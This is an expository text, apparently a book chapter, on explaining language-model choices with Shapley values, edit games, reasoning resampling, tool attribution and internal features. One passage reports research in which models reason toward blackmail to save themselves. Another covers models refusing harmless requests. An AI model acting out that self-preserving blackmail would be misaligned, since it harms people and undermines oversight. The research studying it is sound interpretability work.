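Four open-weight models answered the questions: Google's Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Qwen 3.8 27B. Reasoning was off, or at its lowest setting in Muse Glimmer, so that the first token of the reply was the answer. The two answer letters usually had nearly all of the probability. For one question, Gemma 4 12B gave them a combined probability of only 5.4%, so the score there compares two answers that the model was unlikely to give.

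The flight question has 49 players. Each price or travel time, together with its unit, is one player. So is every other word, every line break, and every punctuation mark that follows a price or time. An underscore replaces an absent word, while absent line breaks and separate punctuation marks are deleted. The Shapley values are estimated from 1,000 random orders of the players, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question. This seems to be enough, since no Shapley value changed by more than 0.063 when Mohammadi extended one of these games to 10,000 orders.

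### A small share for prices and travel times

On task 7, Muse Glimmer chose Flight A with a probability of 0.438, which is a score of −0.25. These are the results for the four attribute values and the four other words with the most credit:

| Player | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A, 200 dollars | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| Travel time of A, 5 hours | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
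| Price of B, 350 dollars | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| Travel time of B, 2 hours | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" before the second flight | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |

Mohammadi summarizes such results by the *attribute share*, the attribute values' fraction of the total credit, with every credit counted as positive so that opposite ones don't cancel. Here it is 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 12.4% that covers only the error from sampling orders. The "B." that ends the instruction has more credit than the prices and travel times together.

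Two other results show that the model's choice depends substantially on the flights. Removing any one attribute value from the complete question moves the score by 1.50 to 2.31, a large change for a score of −0.25. And in the ten tasks where one flight was plainly better, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 0.9.

These results are compatible because a price means little without the words around it. Suppose the price of A raises the score by 1.9, but only if nine other words are present, among them "Flight", "A:" and "costs". The price comes after all nine in a tenth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.19. Each of the nine other words also gets 0.19, which the attribute share counts as credit for wording. In the complete question, however, the price still raises the score by the full 1.9. The example is artificial, but the actual price of A has almost exactly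 this Shapley value and this effect in the complete question.

The large credits for "B." and "B:" have a different source. All 49 credits add up to about −3.4. The whole question scores −0.25, so the reference must score about +3.1. This means that Muse Glimmer answers "A" with a probability of 0.96 when given only underscores. Restoring "B." alone lowers this to about 0.14, so much of the credit goes to words that make "B" a possible answer. Mohammadi concludes that the answer instruction influenced this model more than the flights did. That is correct for the difference between the question and a row of underscores, but a traveler would ask why the model slightly preferred B to A given the whole question. The left-out effects explain this better. Both prices push toward the cheap flight and both travel times toward the fast one, as expected from someone weighing money against time.

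The price of B has a slightly negative Shapley value but a clearly positive left-out effect. Such disagreements in sign are common. In Muse Glimmer's median flight task, the two measures had the same sign for only about 70% of the words.

The attribute share was below one half in every word game, for all four models and all 48 questions. Its median in the flight tasks was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. Medians below one half are less informative than they seem, because only four of the 49 players in these tasks are attribute values. If all players had equal credit, the attribute share would be 8.2%. Even if each attribute value had ten times as much credit as any other word, the share would be 40/85, or 47%. The differences between the models are more informative, because all four divided the credit among the same words.

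### Rewording beside a change of price

The word game requires prompts full of underscores, but Mohammadi also tested changes that leave the question readable or that a reader cannot see. Adding four zero-width spaces, which are invisible characters, raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, which reversed its answer. A fifth brought the probability to exactly 0.500. Five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Blank lines also moved Gemma 4 31B's log-odds over a range of 5.19, although its probability of choosing A never exceeded 0.001.

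Such tests show that an answer changes, but not how much each edit contributes when a researcher makes several together. In the *edit game*, the players are therefore edits and the reference is the original question. Ten edits change only the presentation. For example, one replaces "costs" with "is priced at", another replaces a comma with a semicolon, and another joins the lines that describe the two flights. The eleventh edit changes the offer itself by moving the price of Flight A to its other level, 150 dollars higher or lower. Eleven players form 2,048 combinations, so it was possible to score them all and calculate exact Shapley values.

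| Model | Median credit of the price change | Median ratio of this credit to that of all ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.88 | 1.4 |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.51 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.42 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.74 | 4.2 |

For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the flight tasks. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more in three quarters of the tasks. The comparison favors the edits because it sums the absolute credits of ten players and compares the total with the credit of one. For Muse Glimmer, the edit with the largest median credit was putting the two letters in parentheses, at 0.33, about a fifth of the credit for the price. Still, the joint effect of punctuation and synonyms is of the same order as the effect of the price, which should concern a researcher trying to measure the price effect.

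The wording also changes how much the price matters. Raising the price of A in task 7 lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 3.25 in the original question and by 2.50 after all ten edits. The effects of some edits change sign depending on which other edits are present. Joining the two lines raised the score by 0.38 as the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when added to the other nine, so its Shapley value of −0.08 matches neither effect.

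These effects also change the quantity that market researchers want to measure. Mohammadi estimated how many dollars a model would pay to save an hour of travel. With the original wording, Muse Glimmer's answers implied about $61. Across all combinations of the ten edits, the estimate ranged from $47 to $86. The ranges for the other three models were $12 to $15 wide.

Word credits were a poor guide to which phrases in a question were risky to reword. Mohammadi ranked the edits in each flight task by their own credit and by the credit of the words they touched. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Neither result is wrong, because the two games measure different things, but an analyst who wants to know whether a synonym would change the answer has to test it directly.

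### The word "only" in 1,024 wordings

Marketers often write "only 200 dollars" to make a price seem small. When Mohammadi inserted "only" before the price of Flight A in task 7, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible characters produced exactly the same rise, so this result alone doesn't show that the model responds to framing as people are supposed to.

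The ten presentation edits combine to give 1,024 wordings of the same question, and the test was repeated in each. Adding "only" made the cheaper flight less likely in 429 wordings and more likely in 347, and left its probability unchanged in the other 248. The average effect on the log-odds was −0.01. Muse Glimmer's scores mostly move in steps of 1/16, so some of the unchanged cases may hide very small effects. One person chose the ten edits, and other edits could give a different count. Even with these limitations, the results don't support the original finding, because the direction of the effect depended on details such as whether the question said "costs" or "is priced at".

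The word "only" had a more consistent effect in other models, but in the wrong direction. It lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings for Gemma 4 31B and in 994 for Gemma 4 12B.

For Gemma 4 12B, "only" has a Shapley value of +0.31 in the word game, with a standard error of 0.04, so it seems to favor the cheaper flight. But in a direct test on complete questions, adding "only" lowered the log-odds of that flight by 1.00 in the original wording and by 3.04 on average. An advertiser who relied on the Shapley value would have inserted "only" and lost customers. The value is correctly calculated, but it averages over prompts with missing words, where "only" apparently has a different effect.

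Adding a word can also change the credit of its neighbors. In Muse Glimmer's word game, the credit of A's price fell from 0.19 to 0.07 when "only" was added, although the word was supposed to emphasize the price. "Only" itself got 0.07, so the two together had less credit than the price had before.

### Describing the respondent

Researchers who simulate a survey often tell the model whom to imitate. Mohammadi placed three such descriptions before the flight question, with each clause of the description as one more player. These are the results for Gemma 4 12B on task 7:

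| Description | Probability of the cheaper flight | Attribute share | Share of all credit that goes to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 21.2% | 0% |
| A consumer | 0.562 | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| A budget-conscious consumer who compares prices | almost 1 | 45.8% | 12.6% |
| The same, with age, job and travel habits | almost 1 | 42.5% | 8.1% |

The attribute share here leaves out the description's own credit, so it remains comparable from row to row.

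Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" turned a clear preference into a nearly even choice, even though it gives no information about what the respondent likes. The sentence received only 1% of the credit, so anyone looking for the cause of the change in a list of word credits would probably overlook it. One reason its share was so small is that it seems to affect the choice through the other words. With it, the prices and travel times received a third of the credit for the question instead of a fifth. The median attribute share rose in all four models under all three descriptions, though for Muse Glimmer it rose only from 8.6% to at most 11.9%.

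A budget-conscious consumer should prefer the cheaper flight, so the model is following its instructions in the last two rows. The second row is more worrying for survey research because a researcher might add such a sentence as a formality.

### How the choice of players changes the share

Mohammadi checked how much the attribute share depends on the design of the game, using Qwen and the 16 flight tasks. Deleting absent words, replacing them with random tokens, or dividing probabilities or log-probabilities instead of log-odds made little difference. The median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. The choice of players made a large difference. In the table, the last column shows what the four players that contain the attribute values would get if all players had equal credit:

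| Players | Median attribute share | Share with equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| 49 words, values and marks | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Ten phrases | 40.8% | 40% |
| The four values, and all other words as one player | 64.7% | 80% |

When the players are ten phrases, a price is grouped with words such as "costs" and gets credit for them too. When all the other words form one player, their positive and negative credits can cancel out. The prices and travel times receive more than an equal share of the credit in the first game, about an equal share in the second and less in the third, although the model and the questions are the same. A statement such as "the products receive 19% of the credit" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the words were grouped into players.

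The share is also more stable than the individual credits it summarizes. When random tokens or deletions replaced the underscores, only 71% to 75% of the credits kept their sign, and their rank correlation with the original credits was between 0.58 and 0.67. Changing the scale of the score altered the credits much less, with a correlation of 0.94. An analyst can therefore trust the share more than a claim that a particular word favored Flight A.

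Qwen's score for the same prompt could differ by as much as 0.25 depending on which other prompts the computer processed at the same time. The other three models didn't have this problem. Many of the credits are small, so this noise may have caused some of the sign changes.

### Experiments without Shapley values

Many studies of models' choices change the question and count the answers, without dividing credit among parts of the input. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to study agents that buy products for people. The agent sees eight products in two rows of four and picks one.

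In the simplest tests, the products were identical except for one detail. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. When one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it in about a quarter of trials. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes. An attribution method is unnecessary here because only one detail could have influenced the choice.

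In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions, adding labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They fitted a statistical model in which every detail adds a fixed amount to a product's appeal, measured as a difference in log-odds, like the credits in the word game. Being in the top row instead of the bottom row added 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, the odds of choosing a product were 3.4 times as high in the top row as for an otherwise identical product in the bottom row. GPT-4.1 also strongly favored the first column, which Claude tended to avoid.

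Every page in this experiment was one that a shop could have shown, so the results don't depend on how a model reacts to missing words. Labels were randomly assigned to products, so the estimates also measure what the labels caused. But the estimates are averages over thousands of pages and can't explain why the agent bought one particular stapler. The formula also adds up separate effects, so it would miss a label that helps cheap products and hurts expensive ones. The edit game can detect this because it scores every combination of details, but with 20 details it would need over a million prompts for a single question.

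The two approaches could work together. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. The product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments. An edit game with each changed sentence as a player could show which sentences produced the gain. Such findings may not hold after a model update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row.

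Moral choices raise similar problems. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted their results. Changing the names of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments are untenable. Their findings fit the result for the flight question, where the labels and the instruction received much of the credit.

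### Interactions that change with the template

A model can give the same answer to two versions of a question and still combine the words differently. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden changes in 50 open models, using multiple-choice questions such as which of four animals does not lay eggs. The words of the question and the options were the players, and the words around them, such as "Answers:", formed a fixed template. They made a trivial change to the template, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS".

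Their interactions are closely related to the pieces used to prove that the Shapley value is unique. Each group of words $S$ has an effect

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S'),$$

which is the part of the group's value that none of its smaller groups explains. For "smoke" and "spreading" this gives 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, as before. A word's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in all the groups to which it belongs. Qin and colleagues also allow effects that occur when any one word of a group is present, which leaves fewer large effects to consider.

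In the example about eggs, the change to capitals made one model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06. A plausible explanation is that the model lost the connection between the negation and the right animal.

Across questions where the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Most of the others more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed similar. Even where the answer stayed the same, most large interactions were unstable. Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive, and adding solved examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity.

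Qin and colleagues argue that the interactions faithfully represent the model's reasoning because they reproduce its score for every masked prompt. This isn't enough to show that they do, because any list of scores can be decomposed this way, even a list of random numbers. Their finding that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions come close to reproducing all the scores is better evidence, since that wouldn't be true of random scores.

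Part of the instability may come from how interactions are calculated. The interaction among four words is a sum of 16 scores with alternating signs, so independent errors in the scores grow fourfold on average, and for six words they grow eightfold. Interactions among many words would therefore look unstable even if the template caused only small random shifts in each score. Qin and colleagues find that these interactions change the most. The changes can also cancel when one adds up the shares to get a word's Shapley value, so the figures don't show how far that value would move. They are still a reason to repeat an audit with a second template before explaining a choice by a particular combination of words.

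### Refusals of harmless requests

Chat models also choose whether to answer, and they sometimes refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. Shapley values seem well suited to finding that word. Suppose a model refuses the question "Which poison kills weeds in gravel?" and either "poison" or "kills" is enough to make it refuse. As in the rule with "fire" or "smoke", the Shapley values credit both words, although deleting either one alone would not stop the refusal. The analyst can then check the result with a question that avoids both words, such as "Which product removes weeds from gravel?"

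The score is harder to define than for the flights, because no single letter identifies a refusal. A refusal and a helpful reply might both start with "I". The analyst could sample several replies to each prompt, have a person or a program label the refusals, and use the log-odds of refusing as the score. Given only the masked prompt "_ poison _ _ _ _", however, a model may well ask what the user wants to know, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. How the analyst labels that reply affects the credit of every word in the question.

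The word "weeds" could also get negative credit for the refusal, because it makes the request look harmless. A developer who wants fewer such refusals would learn from this that the model does react to the innocent context, but not strongly enough to comply.

### SHAP on a substitute model

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) reports SHAP values for texts about models' choices, but does not apply SHAP to the models that made the choices. People and two versions of GPT-3.5 responded to 60 dilemmas, each time with a yes or no and a short justification. Another 230 people then read a selection of these replies, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it.

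Garcia and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 100 decision trees, to predict outcomes including who had written a justification, who the reader believed had written it, and whether the reader agreed. They then computed SHAP values for the forest to find out which words mattered. A high value for a word can mean that the word helped the forest predict machine authorship. It doesn't mean that the word led GPT-3.5 to say yes or no, because the words come from the justifications and not from the dilemma that GPT-3.5 read.

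The study's evidence about the models' choices comes from comparing answers to different dilemmas. The later version of GPT-3.5 approved far more readily of diverting a runaway boxcar toward one person than of pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. The journal version, *A moral Turing test*, also presents this as a known framing effect that the models reproduce. The two kinds of dilemma differ in many words, so the comparison doesn't show which words made the difference.

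Garcia and colleagues chose the forest because it predicted about as well as the language models they had tried for the same task and was easier to interpret. That choice is reasonable for learning about patterns in the texts, but riskier for explaining an agent. Suppose someone collects 10,000 reports with the building agent's decisions and trains a forest to predict them. If "smoke" and "stairwell" nearly always occur together, the forest may rely on "stairwell" while the agent relies on "smoke". The forest could still predict almost every decision correctly, but its SHAP values, even though exact, would attribute those decisions to the wrong word.

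Such a substitute needs only a record of past decisions, so it works even when the agent is no longer available, and it avoids giving the agent prompts full of gaps. But if "smoke" and "stairwell" never occur apart in the record, we can't tell from the record whether the credit the substitute assigns to each word also holds for the agent. Someone with access to the agent could find out by submitting two short reports, one that mentions only smoke and one that mentions only the stairwell.

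## Reasoning, tools and internal features between the words and the action

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act. A word in the prompt can then influence the action directly, because the prompt is still part of the model's input when it chooses, and indirectly, by changing the reasoning. Mohammadi avoided this complication by turning reasoning off or down. Deployed agents often have reasoning turned on, and their actions may also depend on tools, instruction files and earlier steps.

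### One word with two credits

Suppose the building agent gets a report that contains the words "urgent" and "smoke". Before choosing, it writes, "The sender considers this urgent, so people may be in danger." An analyst who masks "urgent" in the report has to decide what to do with this sentence. One option is to keep it, so that only the report changes. The other is to delete it and let the model write new reasoning from the masked report. These are two different games, shown here with invented scores:

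| Words present | Score with the original reasoning kept | Score with new reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| "urgent" | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| "smoke" | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| both | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the analyst keeps the reasoning fixed, "urgent" adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. If the model writes new reasoning, "urgent" adds 2 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. By additivity, the difference of 2.5 is the word's credit for the effect of rewriting the reasoning. This could be called the word's influence through the reasoning, but it depends on which reasoning the analyst keeps. If the analyst kept the reasoning that the model writes when "urgent" is masked, the word's direct credit of 0.5 might change.

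Someone who asks why the building was evacuated probably wants the 3.0, since a report without "urgent" would have led to different reasoning. The 0.5, calculated with the reasoning kept, helps check whether the reasoning contains everything the choice depended on. If every word gets almost no credit this way, that may mean it does, unless the reasoning ends with a sentence like "So I will evacuate", which the model may just be following.

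The game with new reasoning also takes a lot of compute, because reasoning varies between attempts and the model has to write it many times for each version of the report.

### A hint that survives in the reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a hint influences a model's answer through its reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 without it. The researchers kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one piece of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

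They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of this reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. An analyst who masked the hint but kept the reasoning would therefore underestimate the hint's influence.

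The rise alone doesn't prove that the hint was responsible, because reasoning that ended in "B" once will tend to lead to "B" again, whatever caused the first "B". Comparing it with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would isolate the part due to the hint. Better evidence comes from comparing what the model wrote with and without the hint. The token "Wait", which often comes before the model rechecks its reasoning, appeared 30% less often with the hint. Someone searching the reasoning for signs of the hint could easily miss this, because the main sign is an expression of doubt that is missing from the text.

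Macar and colleagues also studied how a candidate's name affects a hiring decision. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to offer an interview for an IT job, using eight résumés and changing only the name on each to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model generated 500 reasoning traces for each pairing of résumé and name. The researchers grouped sentences with similar meanings and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified were among those that lowered the chance most, and some kinds of sentence were more common with one name than with another.

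Together, these two measurements show a route from the name to the decision. If a name makes the remark about being overqualified 10 percentage points more common, and the remark lowers the chance of an interview by 20 points, this route accounts for 2 points of the difference between candidates. A Shapley value for the name, computed with new reasoning, would include this effect but wouldn't show that it came from the remark.

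### Which sentences of the reasoning matter

Whether the reasoning is kept or rewritten also affects which of its sentences seem important. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

In one test, researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. Sentences that carried out a calculation changed the answers most. In the other test, the model replaced a sentence with a new one and then finished the solution, again 100 times. The researchers counted only the attempts in which the new sentence had a different meaning. In this test, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about the work so far mattered most.

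Both results make sense. After writing "I'll convert the number to binary", the model is no closer to the answer, so forcing it to answer right then shows little effect from the plan. But the plan leads to the calculation that determines the answer. The calculation itself has a large effect, although the plan had already made it almost certain to appear. The study shows that the importance of a step depends on whether later steps can change, but it covers only ten mathematics problems and can't establish that plans matter most in other tasks.

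Macar and colleagues applied the second kind of test to a scenario in which models appear to blackmail someone to save themselves. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail. A model often repeats a removed idea a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed what the models did. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical, was 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

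They suggest that the statements about survival were closer to justifications after the fact than to causes. The experiment shows that writing these sentences made little difference, but it doesn't rule out that a threat described in the prompt caused the blackmail, because the model could still read the prompt. Similarly, removing "smoke" has no effect on the building agent if "fire" remains and either word is enough. Testing the threat itself would require removing it from the prompt and letting the model reason again.

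The measured effect of changing a model's reasoning also depends on where the new sentence comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons not to go ahead. The rate of blackmail changed little when they wrote these sentences themselves or took them from other reasoning. The effects were much larger when they sampled continuations from the model and chose one with the desired meaning, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail completely. An analyst who edits the reasoning by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no influence.

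### The words behind an explanation

A model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not match what determined the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a test for this, CC-SHAP, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The test computes the input words' credits for the answer and for the explanation, then compares the two lists. The result ranges from −1 to 1, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement. If the building agent's answer depended mainly on "urgent" but its explanation depended mainly on "smoke", the number would be low.

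CC-SHAP works for explanations written before or after the answer and needs no human annotations or specially edited inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank tested it on 100 examples from each of three datasets. One set of eleven averages, for reasoning written before the answer, ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. They count an average of 0.10 or more as high, so even the high averages were far from full agreement.

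Agreement can be low even when the explanation isn't misleading, because writing a sentence about smoke in a stairwell is a different task from choosing between two letters and may depend on words that have no bearing on the choice. A misleading explanation can also have high agreement, since CC-SHAP measures which words influenced the explanation but doesn't check its content. For example, "urgent" could get most of the credit for both the answer and an explanation that mentions only smoke. A low value is a reason to look more closely, perhaps by removing the word given as the reason in the explanation and checking whether the answer changes.

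### Tools and instructions as players

An agent's action may depend more on the tools it can use than on a particular word. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) therefore treats tools as the players. It scores each set of tools by how similar the agent's response with that set is to its response with all the tools, comparing numerical representations of the two texts. One advantage of removing tools rather than masking words is that an agent with three tools instead of eight is still an ordinary agent.

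The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and eight tools, including a calculator, a stock-price service and a Wikipedia search. With eight tools, the method needs about 130 responses instead of 256. Three runs on the same prompts gave very similar credits. In a test with three useful tools and four irrelevant ones, such as a music player, the expected tool got an average credit of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones got 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.

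Horovicz also removed the tool with the most credit, which lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67, and the tool with the least, which lowered it by 0.05. This test is not fully independent of the Shapley values, because the effect of leaving a tool out is already part of its Shapley value. Similarity also doesn't measure quality. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator got a credit between 0.74 and 0.98, though GPT-4o-mini can almost certainly work this out by itself. The credit means that the response changed without the calculator, but the answer may still have been right.

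*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score closer to what a developer cares about, the share of test tasks that an agent completes. The players are the steps of a skill, which is a file of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. The paper reports exact Shapley values for three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which required testing 3,584 versions of the skills on three tasks each.

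The rankings were tested by removing the top-ranked steps one after another and recording the average success rate of all versions without those steps. Success fell fastest when steps were ranked by Shapley value. It fell more slowly when they were ranked by the effect of each step on its own or by the effect of leaving it out, and these rankings contained many ties.

However, this test favors Shapley values. The average success rate of all versions without a given step is lower than the overall average by exactly half of that step's Banzhaf value. Removing the step with the largest Banzhaf value therefore always causes the largest initial fall, and that step often has the largest Shapley value too. A developer who wants to delete one step from the complete skill needs its left-out effect instead. If several steps have a left-out effect of zero, this may correctly show that the agent can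 do without any one of them.

The most valuable step that Liu and colleagues describe has a credit of 0.116. It comes from a factory-scheduling skill and tells the agent when to consider moving a job to another machine. In another skill, a remark that a problem is due to spell-checking or Word's file format has a credit of −0.019. Liu and colleagues conclude that useful steps connect a situation to a decision, while background facts contribute little. This is plausible advice for writing instructions, but it is based on only three skills, and with three test tasks a success rate can take only four values. A credit as small as −0.019 does not justify deleting a step without further tests.

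For longer skills, Liu and colleagues reduce the number of tests needed by choosing new versions that differ by one step from several versions already tested. In one trial, 99 versions gave 206 such comparisons, while sampling random orders gave 130. The estimates are biased because the program samples mostly where the results vary, so they are better suited to ranking steps than to measuring each step's contribution precisely. The method also has trouble with steps that depend on each other, because a step whose removal stops the whole procedure gets a large credit even if its instructions are poor.

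### An action and its result

Credit for an agent's success differs from credit for its action, because success also depends on what happens after the agent acts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) works out this difference for agents that learn from rewards. Its example is a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, but the road to the left is just as short. At the second, the sign points left, and turning right would take the car off the map.

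Suppose the car ignores the distance and turns at random if it can't see the direction. Seeing the direction raises the probability of the indicated turn from 0.5 to 1 at both junctions. The result is measured in points. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gets 10 for arriving. From the first junction it ends up with 8 points whichever way it turns. From the second it gets 9 points if it turns left and −1 if it turns right, or 4 on average if it turns at random.

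| Junction | Credit of the direction for the turn | Credit of the direction for the result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 |

The direction determines the action equally at both junctions but affects the result only at the second. The distance gets no credit for the action or the result. It can still get credit for an observer's prediction of the result, which Beechey and colleagues treat as a third thing to explain. For example, a passenger could use the distance to estimate the arrival time even though the car doesn't use it.

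These credits depend on what the car does when part of the sign is hidden. Beechey and colleagues recommend averaging the car's behavior over the situations that match what is still visible. In the example, 10 miles appears only at the first junction and 2 miles only at the second, so the distance is enough to tell which way the car turns. The distance then gets half of the credit for the turn, even if the car never uses it. The same problem arose with "flames", which got credit because a second model could infer "fire" from it.

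The building agent might call the fire service if it read only about smoke, but evacuate if it also read the word "urgent". If everyone would be safe either way, "urgent" would have a large credit for the action and none for people's safety. To find the second credit, the analyst has to follow what happens after the choice, including later reports and actions. In Beechey and colleagues' definition, information is missing only in the situation being explained, and the agent sees everything again afterward. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this creates a separate problem for every combination of a situation and a set of visible features. They propose training one network to estimate all the results together.

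Credits for actions may still be a useful guide to results. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested how useful on six simulated control tasks, one with a moon lander and five with moving robots. They used SHAP to measure how much each sensor reading influenced the agent's actions. They then replaced one reading at a time with its average value and let the agent perform the task 100 times.

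If SHAP importance predicted the damage perfectly, its correlation with the agent's remaining reward would be close to −1. It was −0.91 for Swimmer, a swimming robot, and −0.83 for the moon lander, but only −0.53 to −0.69 for three of the other robots. It was −0.04 for the last, Hopper, which failed almost equally badly whichever reading was missing. Imprecise SHAP estimates probably don't explain the weaker correlations, because Engelhardt and colleagues found that the values changed little once they used at least five samples to fill in hidden readings.

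They suspect that the risk of falling is the cause. A reading may have little influence on the robot's movements but still prevent the one small error that makes it fall, after which it can't recover. When they trained new Hopper agents, each without one of the readings, most of these agents earned at least about 3,000 points, compared with 3,660 for the original. So most of the readings were crucial to the original agent, though a new agent could learn to do well without any one of them. In general, hiding several readings together often caused a complete failure even when hiding each one alone seemed harmless, which suggests that the agent could use some readings in place of others.

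The experiment also shows that changes in credit over time are easy to misread. In Swimmer, the credit of one reading suddenly went from strongly positive to strongly negative because the action itself had reversed. The reading still contributed in the same direction as before, and it had not become important or changed its role. Anyone comparing word credits from successive steps of a language agent should likewise check first whether the agent changed its action.

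### Features inside the model

All these methods compare inputs with outputs. Evidence from inside the model could help show how it combines the words before it chooses. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, examined Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct while it made simple economic choices. In one game, it could take 50 tokens or accept a gamble with an equal chance of winning a larger amount or nothing. The two options are worth the same on average when the prize is 100. The model usually started to gamble when the prize reached about 125, so it was somewhat cautious.

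Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the numbers inside one layer of the model into a list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. During the lottery, the most active feature was labeled "Probability-based decision making scenarios with explicit numerical comparisons". That fits the task, but the ten most active features also included one about refusing unethical requests.

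A feature can be active without affecting the choice, so testing its effect requires changing it and seeing what the model does. When Fan and colleagues strengthened two features related to risk, the model began to gamble at prizes of about 65 to 75. These features were not among the most active before the change, so a list of the most active features can leave out some that can influence the choice.

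The list also did little to explain the effect of a change in wording. Telling the model that it was "barely" willing to take risks had no effect, but telling it that it was "slightly" willing made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25. Yet when Fan and colleagues gave the model a risk-taking personality in the prompt, its most active features stayed close to the original ones. The prompt must have changed something inside the model, because its choices changed, but the ranking of features didn't show what.

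They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to distinguish cases in which the model gambled from cases in which it didn't. For this game and a second economic game, the probe was right in 82% of new cases. By pushing the internal numbers in the direction the probe had found, they could make the model start gambling at almost any chosen prize between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. This control doesn't establish that the direction represents an attitude to risk. The model gambled mostly when the prize was large, so the probe may have learned to detect large prizes. Pushing in that direction would then make the model act as if the prize were larger, so it would start gambling at smaller prizes.

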